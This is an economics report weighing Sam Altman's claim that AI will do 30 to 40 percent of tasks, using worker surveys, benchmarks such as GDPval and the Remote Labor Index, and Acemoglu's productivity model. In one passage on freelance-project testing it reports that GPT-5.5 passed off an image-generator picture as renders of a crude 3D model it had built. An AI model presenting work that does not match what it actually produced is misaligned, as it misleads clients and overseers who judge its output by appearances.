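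In November 2025, 45 percent of conversations in Anthropic's Claude app were automation by the company's definition, as were 75 percent of the traffic from customers' own software, according to TechInformed. The 45 percent can't be compared with Google's 10 percent because the two companies define automation differently.

In March 2026 Anthropic's economists compared what AI could do with what people use Claude for. According to exposure ratings from 2023, AI could do 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while recorded use of Claude covered 33 percent. Coverage was 75 percent for computer programmers and 67 percent for data entry keyers. It was zero for 30 percent of American workers, because none of their tasks appeared often enough in the usage data to count.

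Data entry keyers can have high coverage even though only 27 percent of them told Bick and colleagues that they use AI, because a task that passes Anthropic's threshold counts for the whole occupation. Customer service representatives rank second in Anthropic's list, but only 30 percent of them use AI. Some of the difference may reflect real AI use, since Anthropic's records also include customers' questions that Claude answers without an employee.

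The published usage data also differ between companies. Bick and colleagues sorted data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft into the same 332 activities and compared how much of each company's traffic went to each activity. On a scale where 1 would mean identical patterns, the highest correlation was 0.38, between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lowest was 0.08, between Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies have different customers and their data were classified in different ways, so no single company's traffic can represent the work of a whole country.

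### From people to hours

Surveys that measure time come closest to measuring the share of tasks that AI does. Bick and colleagues ask people who used AI for work in the past week how many days they used it and for how long each day, then compare the total with all hours worked. They also ask how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI.

Workers used AI during 6.3 percent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the time saved at 2.17 percent of working hours.

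The table gives the main American figures in descending order. They describe much the same economy within about eight months.

| What counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Employees who use AI at work at all | 50% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
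| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms that use AI | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Employees who use AI daily | 13% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Working hours in which people use AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
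| Working hours that AI saves | 2.2% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |

### An estimate of the task share

The formula for the task share uses each task's weight (w), the rate of AI use (a) and how much of the task AI does (d). Nobody has all three figures for every task, but the surveys provide averages.

For every 100 hours that Americans worked in May 2026, AI saved them about 2.2 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 102.2 hours, so AI did 2.1 percent of it. People used AI during 6.3 of the 100 hours they worked. If all the savings came from those 6.3 hours, AI was involved in work that would otherwise have taken 8.5 hours, or 8.3 percent of the original 102.2, and it did 26 percent of that work.

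A second calculation starts from tasks instead of hours. Bick and colleagues show how many tasks fall into each band of AI adoption rates, such as below 10 percent or 10 to 20 percent. If we use the midpoint of each band, the average adoption rate is about 20 percent, so on average about one in five workers who do a task regularly use AI for it. If AI also saves 26 percent of the time in those cases, its share of tasks is about 5 percent.

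The third calculation credits AI with whatever part of a task it does, even if checking the result uses up the time saved. In Epoch AI's data, about one in six of the people who use AI to design software leave most or all of the task to it. If this ratio holds for all tasks, and AI does nine tenths of the work in those cases and a quarter in the rest, it does an average of 36 percent of the work where people use it. The task share is then about 7 percent.

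| Method | Work involving AI (w × a) | AI's part (d) | Task share (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, starting from hours | 8.3% | 26% | 2.1% |
| Time saved, starting from tasks | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| Work carried out, starting from tasks | 20% | 36% | 7% |

The first result rests on the fewest assumptions, but it still assumes that people can judge how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard, and that they would have done the same work anyway. Someone who writes three reports with AI, where one used to be enough, may count the time for all three as saved, which would make the 2.1 percent figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because the longest answer available is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so the survey can't distinguish a programmer who saves five hours from one who saves twenty. As more people delegate large tasks, the survey will miss more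 of what AI does.

The two task-based results also assume that each task takes the same amount of time and that people use AI as much for minor tasks as for their ten most important ones. And they treat "regularly" as "every time", which surely overstates how much people use AI. A lawyer who regularly drafts contracts with AI may still write half of them without it. This overstatement probably explains much of the gap between 20 percent and 8.3 percent in the second column.

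The weakest number is the third calculation's assumption that AI does a quarter of the work when it helps with part of a task, for which there is no direct evidence. If AI did half the work in those cases, the task share would be 11 percent, still little more than a third of the 30 percent at the low end of Altman's prediction.

All three calculations leave out work that AI does with no employee involved, such as answering a customer's call. They also leave out older kinds of AI, because Bick and colleagues ask only about generative AI. There is no good national figure for either. But to bring the total from 7 to 30 percent, unattended AI would have to do nearly a quarter of all the work in the United States, when only about a fifth of firms reported using AI for anything.

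A reasonable estimate of the share of tasks AI does in the United States in the spring of 2026 is therefore 2 to 7 percent. The lower end is more likely if "doing a task" means reducing the work people have to do. Altman's 30 percent is about 14 times the lower figure and 4 times the higher one. The data would support only a guess for Germany or the world economy.

### How fast is it rising?

In the most recent survey by Bick and colleagues when Altman spoke in September 2025, the time saved by AI was 1.7 percent of working hours. By May 2026, it was 2.2 percent. The 1 percent figure that NDTV attributed to Altman, without a traceable source, would have been low but not absurd in September 2025.

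| Survey | Workers using AI for their job | Working hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 2.2% |

Over these eighteen months, the share of workers using AI rose by 46 percent and the time saved by 54 percent. Nearly all of the increase in time saved came from more people using AI, and very little came from each user saving more. Bick and colleagues also found that the average time users spent with AI at work each week stayed flat. The FRED Blog interprets the same data as a sign that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the increase per user is too small to be strong evidence of a trend.

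This matters because the number of users can't much more than double. In May 2026 the average user saved just under 5 percent of their working hours. If every worker in the country used AI and saved as much, AI would still be doing only about 5 percent of the work. The other 25 points needed to reach 30 percent would have to come from AI doing far more of each person's work than it does today.

Allen calculates that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The Census Bureau then changed its question, which made growth harder to track. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share ranged from 17 to 20 percent.

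Projections of the share of work hours saved by AI depend heavily on whether its growth is linear or exponential. The share has been rising by half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would take about 55 years to reach 30 percent. If it keeps growing by a third each year, as it has since late 2024, it would reach 30 percent in the middle of 2035 and 40 percent about a year later. Six quarters of survey data are too few to show which pattern it is following, and both projections assume that people keep using AI much as they did in May 2026. A model that could reliably do whole tasks would break the trend, because it would save more time for people who already use AI every day.

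## How many tasks are AI models able to do?

In 2026 the best AI models matched or beat human professionals on 83 percent of the tasks in one leading test and 41 percent in another. The scores differ mainly because the second test assigns more work at a time, using whole freelance projects instead of single tasks with full written instructions. Both tests leave out physical work, so neither score is directly comparable with Altman's 30 to 40 percent of tasks in the economy.

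### Ratings of what AI could do

Before anyone had tested AI on a wide range of occupations, economists relied on people's judgement of each task. In the best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues, from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, counted a task in O*NET as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Human annotators and GPT-4 each rated every task.

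By these ratings, a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15 percent of US workers' tasks. With software built around the model, the share rose to between 47 and 56 percent. About 80 percent of workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were.

The annotators rated the tasks from one-line descriptions, and nobody tested a model on them. Their ratings reflect what seemed possible in early 2023. Economists still use the ratings because they cover the whole list of tasks.

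*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used GPT-4 to identify tasks where a language model could reduce the time needed by at least 10 percent, instead of the 50 percent used in earlier research. GPT-4 picked 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 62.6 percent. Most of these tasks only partly involve text. For example, a repair may qualify because the mechanic has to write it up afterwards.

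Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. The tasks they can do take up 34 percent of working hours. The paper rates driving and warehouse work as highly exposed to robots, and nursing and general repairs as less exposed, even in tightly controlled settings. It estimates that tasks exposed to either robots or language models take up about 80 percent of working hours. Subtracting the 34 percent exposed to robots leaves about 46 percent exposed to language models, and more if some tasks are exposed to both.

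So exposure passed Altman's 30 to 40 percent long ago, but the ratings don't measure how often a model would do these tasks properly.

### Single tasks with full instructions

OpenAI announced its own test, *GDPval*, on 25 September 2025, the day Burgard interviewed Altman. OpenAI's researchers chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into test tasks. Each task included a written request, any files needed and the product the professional had delivered, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet.

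The AI gets the same request and files as the professional. Other professionals from the occupation compare the two products without knowing which is which. The AI wins if they prefer its work and ties if they find the two equally good. OpenAI adds wins and ties together, so a model that always tied would score 100 percent. A loss means the professional's work was better, though the AI's may still be usable.

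In the first results, which covered 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47 percent and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, on 38.8 percent, CoinGeek reported. OpenAI published the results on the day Altman said "30, 40%". He didn't mention the test to Burgard, and the similar figures may be a coincidence. If he did have the test in mind, he was stretching a result for selected office tasks to cover the whole economy.

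OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 had won or tied 83 percent of comparisons on work that takes experienced people hours. That was more than double GPT-5's score, and the increase took less than six months.

*GDPval* covers a few tasks in each of a few dozen occupations. Mertens and colleagues have so far tested 6,648 of the tasks that passed their 10 percent screen, and these span nearly all US occupations. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The researchers then gave the examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited answers to 700 words.

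The judges were Americans recruited online, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. A 7 means a manager could use the answer as is, but it only just meets the requirements. An 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. The researchers threw out about 43 percent of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible responses, and collected it again. They ended up with more than 60,000 ratings.

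Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Newer models did better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate (a score of at least 7) rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

Many news reports give lower figures from an earlier version of the study, which used about 17,000 ratings. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported in April that models had gone from about 50 percent in 2024 to 65 percent in 2025, and would reach 80 to 95 percent by 2029. The July revision uses more than three times as many ratings. In it, Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on how long the task is, and 85 to 96 percent for work at least as good as an average employee's.

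The projection assumes that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year. At a 60 percent success rate, a model succeeds 1.5 times for every failure, and at 70 percent it succeeds 2.3 times. Rising from 60 to 70 percent in a year and a quarter means the odds multiply by about 1.4 a year. If that growth continues to the start of 2030, models will succeed ten or eleven times for every failure, or about 91 percent of the time. The method assumes that progress slows near 100 percent, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

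Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because they doubt that companies can keep increasing computing power as fast as they have. But the newest model they studied dates from August 2025, so the 70 percent figure describes AI as it was when Altman made his remark, and AI has changed a good deal since then.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built the test from 240 real projects in 23 kinds of freelance work. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test.

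In one project, a client wants a 3D model and photorealistic images showing an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the client supplies a voice recording and wants a one-minute animated ad for a tree-care company. The AI works as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself with ordinary software. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they find the AI's work at least as good.

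When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the next scores, from Anthropic's comparisons of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent of the projects acceptably, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 percent) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8 percent).

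Some of the rise up to July came from a better set-up. The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second AI that reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for most other models. The professionals had charged an average of about $580. Firms can set up their own agents in the same way, so this doesn't make the scores less relevant.

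The jump from 15.8 to 41.3 percent on the freelance projects in four months is hard to reconcile with the gradual progress that Mertens and colleagues describe. They contrast "crashing waves", where AI suddenly becomes able to do a whole class of tasks, with "rising tides", where it gets a little better at everything. Their data fit the second pattern, with gains of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Part of the explanation may be that a project has many parts that all have to be good enough, so a model that improves slightly at each part can go from failing most projects to passing many.

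The two teams also agree that long tasks aren't much harder for AI than short ones. In the MIT data, AI's success rate is only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. On the freelance projects, the July models did no worse on longer work. Earlier research on programming had found that success fell steeply with length, which led many people to expect AI to take over short tasks first. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI's failures depend more on the skill involved than on length. In July, models still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a trained musician, but they finished some digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours.

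The projects are a poor sample of the economy. They lean towards design, video, animation and 3D modelling, which few employees do. Many require the AI to operate complicated graphics software, which is one of its weaker skills, so AI may do better on an accountant's work than on these projects.

The other tests don't fill the gap either. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, looked at 29 public tests that AI agents have not yet mastered. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that these tests cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O*NET, or 5 percent. Mercor sells such tests and so has an interest in finding gaps, but the gap is large however the tasks are counted.

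### What tests leave out

Employees know things like which client hates long emails and why last year's budget has a shortfall. Test designers have to write this context down or choose tasks that don't depend on it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes much of the difference between *GDPval* and the freelance projects to this, since OpenAI's requests are detailed and clients' briefs often leave things out. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider even the freelance projects too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a digital profession.

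Epoch AI, where both of them work, tested models on its own staff's tasks instead, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the context themselves, and Epoch AI graded them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 percent. The score is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, so a model could score 65 percent without finishing any task to the required standard. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard either. Epoch AI is one small research institute with unusual work, but few other employers have published similar tests.

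Work also has to be right every time. Suppose a model gets a routine task right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes happen at random. If someone's day contains five such tasks, the model will get all five right on only about 86 percent of days (0.97^5), so it will make at least one mistake about one day in seven.

A test that gives a model a single attempt at each task can't show whether the model would succeed at the same task again. An average success rate also doesn't show whether the failures are spread across all kinds of task or limited to a few, which a firm could keep for people.

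An occasional failure matters more in some jobs than in others. A marketing assistant can throw away a bad slogan, but one law firm publicly apologised after fake AI-generated citations appeared in a bankruptcy filing (Fortune, 2026). Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any field in the MIT study, just under 50 percent. In the April version, the MIT researchers warned that widespread automation might be some way off where there is little tolerance for errors.

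When some results are wrong and nobody knows which, a person has to check them all. Suppose AI succeeds at a task with probability p, and checking its work takes a fraction c of the time the task takes by hand. The person always spends c on checking and, when the AI has failed, does the whole task as well. The expected time is c + (1 − p), so the time saved is

d = p − c

This d is AI's part of the task in the formula for the task share. If a report takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check, a model with a 70 percent success rate saves 45 percent of the time. With a 41 percent success rate, it saves only 16 percent. (A failed attempt that the person can repair would save more than this, and an error that the person misses would cost more.)

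Checking AI's work can take expertise. In one of the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from it. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge. It ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. Firms therefore can't yet trust AI to do the checking.

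Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though still well behind them in parts of many tasks. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. The highest success rate in the MIT results was 69 percent, in installation, maintenance and repair, and construction was close behind at 68 percent. The test covered only the written part of those jobs, so these rates don't measure whether a model can do the physical work, such as fixing a boiler.

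### Is this enough for 30 to 40 percent?

Multiplying the share of work open to language models by their success rate gives a rough estimate of how much they can do. By a simple count, 62.6 percent of tasks passed the MIT screen. At least 46 percent of work is exposed when measured by hours, according to Anthropic's figures, and 52 percent when measured by wages, according to Bouquet and Sheffi. These shares use different definitions of exposure, so small differences between the columns mean little.

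| Test and success rate | By number of tasks | By hours | By wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects, November 2026 (41%) | 26% | 19% | 21% |
| MIT text tasks, third quarter of 2025 (70%) | 44% | 32% | 36% |
| *GDPval*, March 2026 (83%) | 52% | 38% | 43% |

If being able to do a task means producing an acceptable result from complete instructions, AI models can already do 30 to 40 percent of today's work. How the tasks are weighted hardly changes this. Weighting them by hours gives the lowest figures, and even then the results of both tests of single tasks fall inside Altman's range. Simply counting tasks gives the highest figures but is the least reliable method, because it counts a mechanic's whole task as done by AI when AI only writes the report.

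If AI has to take a vague request and deliver a finished project, it can do about a fifth of the work measured by hours or wages, and about a quarter measured by number of tasks, all below the 30 to 40 percent Altman predicted. Measured by hours, the best model would have to complete about 65 percent of the freelance projects to reach 30 percent, and 87 percent of them to reach 40 percent.

The table is based on the assumption that models do as well on all exposed work as on the test tasks, which is generous given how much context the tests supply. It also leaves out the time people spend checking the work. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the figures by hours fall to about 7, 21 and 27 percent, all below Altman's range. To reach 30 percent of working time, models would need a higher success rate than any of those used here, or the work would have to be very quick for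 people to check.

If robots could do all the physical tasks in Anthropic's index anywhere, rather than mostly in limited settings, they would add as much as 34 percent of hours to the total and bring AI above 40 percent on any of the tests. That is a long way off, even ignoring the cost of robots, because Anthropic estimates that they become able to do only about 2 percent of the remaining physical work each year. Any large increase in the next few years will have to come from work on computers, where the best score for whole projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in little more than a year.

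## What share do economists expect, and what would it add to output?

Economists' figures for the share of tasks that AI will affect range from about 5 percent within ten years to 30 percent by 2030, which is the low end of Altman's prediction. The 5 percent figure comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and expects AI to raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. The 30 percent figure comes from a scenario by Anthropic's economists, in which GDP ends up 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

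### Did any economist answer Altman?

No named economist appears to have publicly responded to Altman's figure in English or German, either in autumn 2025 or after Fortune republished its story in June 2026. Most coverage, including midian182's and Storyboard18's, only repeated the figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez compared Altman's views only with those of other technology executives, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who expected AI to do almost everything better than people by 2027.

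Economists discussing AI and work at the time were addressing a different question. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes a study with the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations in the US had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The study covers jobs up to 2025, while Altman's prediction is about future tasks. The Financial Times quoted Acemoglu on AI hype on 1 October 2025, according to MIT Stone Center's *AI is not killing jobs, US study finds* (2025). In April 2026 he disputed a different forecast, a warning by Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear, according to MIT Stone Center's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn't convinced by Anthropic CEO's warning* (2026).

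Readers could confuse Altman's figure with one Acemoglu gives in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Acemoglu uses "30%, 40%" for the share of new graduates who might fail to find jobs, which he fears could lead to revolution. Fortune published the interview on 21 June 2026, about an hour and a half before it republished the Altman story, but the interview doesn't mention Altman.

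The forecasts below are therefore independent estimates of roughly the quantity Altman was talking about, and none of them is a reply to him.

### How Acemoglu gets to 5 percent

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem, which lets economists add up savings on individual tasks:

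productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources. The calculation is the same whether AI replaces some bookkeepers or makes all of them faster.

Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks from ratings in the study by Eloundou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 estimated how much of each task AI could do. He counted a task as exposed if the estimate was more than half, which left 4,089 tasks out of about 19,000. He then grouped the tasks by occupation and weighted each occupation by its total wages. By this measure, 20 percent of the work in the US was exposed.

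AI doesn't pay for itself on every exposed task. Acemoglu had no estimate of how often AI in general would pay, so he borrowed one from a study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision. Acemoglu applied that percentage to all exposed tasks:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

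This is the source of his often-quoted 5 percent.

Acemoglu based his estimate of the cost saving on two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave office workers writing tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and those with access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company's customer service staff, who resolved queries about 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu averaged the two results to get 27 percent. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers using AI finished 56 percent faster, because the task was unusually well defined and the AI had trained on plenty of similar code.

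Firms also pay for buildings, machines and software, so a 27 percent saving on labour is a smaller saving overall. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of value added in the industries concerned, adjusted for how exposed they are:

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

AI therefore makes the affected tasks 14.4 percent cheaper. Multiplying this by the share of tasks gives the gain in productivity over ten years:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

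Acemoglu considers even this estimate too high, because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than others. Writing a press release is easy to learn because there are many examples and people broadly agree on what a good one looks like. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client depends more on context, and success is harder to measure. He classed about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy and assumed that AI would save only about a quarter as much on the rest. These assumptions lower the estimated productivity gain to 0.53 percent.

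GDP rises by more than productivity because firms invest more in response. If the capital stock grows in proportion to GDP, GDP rises 1.75 times as much as productivity, or by 0.93 to 1.16 percent. A stronger investment response could raise that to 1.56 percent, but Acemoglu points out that the extra investment comes at the expense of consumption.

Two years later, his estimates had barely changed. Lichtenberg reports them as about 5 percent of tasks, a 0.55 percent gain in productivity and a 1 to 1.5 percent gain in GDP.

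### What 30 to 40 percent would add

Altman gave Burgard no figure for output, but we can calculate one with Acemoglu's formula. If AI made 30 percent of tasks 14.4 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 4.3 percent, or by 5.8 percent if it did so for 40 percent of tasks. GDP would end up about 8 to 10 percent higher, which over ten years is less than one extra percentage point of growth a year.

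This is much smaller than the share of tasks AI affects because AI saves only part of the wages for those tasks. Suppose production costs total $100 in an economy where AI affects 40 percent of tasks. Those tasks cost $40, of which about $21 is wages. If AI saves 27 percent of those wages and all other costs stay the same, the total falls by just under $6.

The gain in output depends as much on how much AI saves per task as on how many tasks it affects. The table changes only the saving on labour and keeps Acemoglu's other assumptions.

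| Labour saved on affected tasks | Productivity gain at 30% of tasks | At 40% | GDP gain at 30% of tasks | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (Acemoglu) | 4.3% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 28.2% | 37.5% |

The first row describes people working somewhat faster with AI's help. In the last row, AI takes over the tasks completely at almost no cost, and the people who did them find other, equally productive work. That is closer to delegation, the reading that best fits Altman's words. His remark is consistent with a GDP gain of 8 percent or nearly 40 percent, depending on how literally one takes "done".

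Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, so the larger numbers in the table are only rough. As AI makes some things much cheaper, people may spend more on things it can't make, such as a haircut or a place in a nursing home. The economy would then depend more on the tasks that AI hasn't improved, and output would grow by less than the table shows.

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks would also reduce the gain. He classifies only about 14.5 percent of the economy as easy tasks exposed to AI, so AI would have to do many hard tasks to reach 30 percent. If it saved as little on those as he assumes, productivity would rise by only 2.7 percent with AI doing 30 percent of tasks, and by 3 percent with AI doing 40 percent. But an AI that could do that many tasks well would presumably save more on the hard ones than he assumes.

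### Have his inputs held up?

Acemoglu's inputs date from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. The office workers in the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and GPT-4 produced the exposure ratings. Surveys of American workers in 2026 provide a check on two of his numbers.

| | Acemoglu, within ten years | Surveys, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for which people use AI | 4.6% | 8.3% |
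| Labour saved on that work | 27% | 26% |
| Share of all labour saved | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The survey column uses Bick and colleagues' time-saving figures, as worked out earlier. Acemoglu's estimate of the saving on each task has held up remarkably well, even though the models have improved so much, but he underestimated how much work AI would affect. Two years into his ten-year period, people were already using AI for nearly twice as much work as he expected by the end, though the comparison is inexact because he weighted tasks by wages and the surveys count hours.

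If workers had used all the time AI saved them by the spring of 2026 to produce more, the productivity gain would be about 1.1 percent by his formula, compared with the 0.66 percent he calls an upper bound for the whole decade. But workers estimated the savings themselves, and someone who finishes a report an hour early may not do anything useful with the hour. People also use AI for some tasks where it wouldn't be profitable for their employer after the costs of subscriptions, training and mistakes.

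National statistics don't yet show clearly how much of the saved time has turned into output. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who did most of their analysis at the Federal Reserve Board in June 2026, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. They also conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind the customer service experiment, is more optimistic. He calculated that US productivity rose 2.7 percent in 2025 and saw this as a sign that the benefits of AI were starting to appear (Fortune, 2026).

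In the survey, the time that generative AI saved rose from 1.4 to 2.0 percent of working hours between November 2024 and November 2025. Even if workers had turned every extra minute into output, this would account for only about 0.6 points of that 2.7 percent increase. So AI may have made a real contribution in 2025, but most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, unless the survey misses a great deal.

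Acemoglu's weakest input is the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, 23 percent, which comes from computer vision. A system that checks products for scratches usually has to be set up for that one purpose, so a small factory may never recover the cost. But a firm can use the same language model for contracts, invoices and emails, and its employees can start without a special setup. Acemoglu says that extending the figure to all AI is "not an innocuous step", and that he had no other source. He also calculated that if computer vision became 10 percent cheaper every year, the share would rise to 30 percent and the productivity gain to about 0.9 percent.

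Acemoglu's estimate that 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI also looks low now. Bouquet and Sheffi, using a looser definition, estimate that exposed tasks account for 52 percent of wages. If using AI were profitable in 23 percent of that work, as Acemoglu assumes, it would affect 12 percent of tasks and raise productivity by 1.7 percent. Using AI would have to be profitable in 58 percent of the exposed work to reach Altman's 30 percent, and in 77 percent to reach his 40 percent.

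Some of Acemoglu's reasons for caution are also out of date. He thought even 4.6 percent might be too high, partly because fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms would be slow to follow. By the spring of 2026, 17 to 20 percent of firms were using it. Investing in AI is different from using it, but a firm can now use AI without investing much. His other main reason still applies. Firms have to reorganise before they get the full benefit of a new technology, and he cites research suggesting that this took at least 20 years for earlier digital technologies.

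### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's calculation covers savings on tasks that people do now. He lists several other ways AI could raise output and explains why he leaves them out.

AI could improve work that machines already do. For example, software already screens network traffic for attacks, and better AI could make it more effective without taking any tasks from people. Acemoglu ignores such improvements because, he argues, the tasks that generative AI affects are mostly different from those that robots and earlier software took over. That argument is weaker for software than for factory robots. Every cheaper or better automated system adds to output, and his 4.6 percent includes none of these improvements.

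Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than all the savings on old ones. He told Lichtenberg that AI would help workers most by letting them do things they couldn't do before, and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He leaves new tasks out of his estimate because he doesn't think AI companies are trying to create them. New tasks wouldn't count towards Altman's figure either, but they would count towards GDP, so the economy could grow faster if AI did 20 percent of the old tasks and people invented many new ones than if AI did 40 percent and people invented none.

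Not all new products make people better off. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students would pay to keep their own social media accounts but would also pay to have everyone, themselves included, stop using the platforms. He calculates, very tentatively, that AI could add 2 percent to GDP through addictive apps, manipulative advertising and the contest between hackers and security firms, while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption.

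The last omission is science, because Acemoglu thought in 2024 that AI was unlikely to change research on a large scale within ten years. That assumption already looks doubtful. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP by itself, and a new drug or material can take many years to reach the market. So Acemoglu may be wrong about the science but still roughly right about its effect on output by 2034.

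### Would large gains require general intelligence?

In his June 2026 interview, Acemoglu said that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. He doubted AGI was near. In his view, current models can't sense the mood of a group or connect distant ideas, and they fail where human judgement matters most.

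His own formula suggests that if AI saved 27 percent of labour on 30 percent of tasks, productivity would rise by 4.3 percent, more than six times his estimate. This assumes AI helps no more per task than workers already report. Reaching that level would take much wider use, better software and a lot of reorganisation, but not necessarily AGI. His argument is stronger for the bottom row of the table, where AI does whole tasks without help, because a firm can only stop paying for human labour on a task if AI can handle the unusual cases too.

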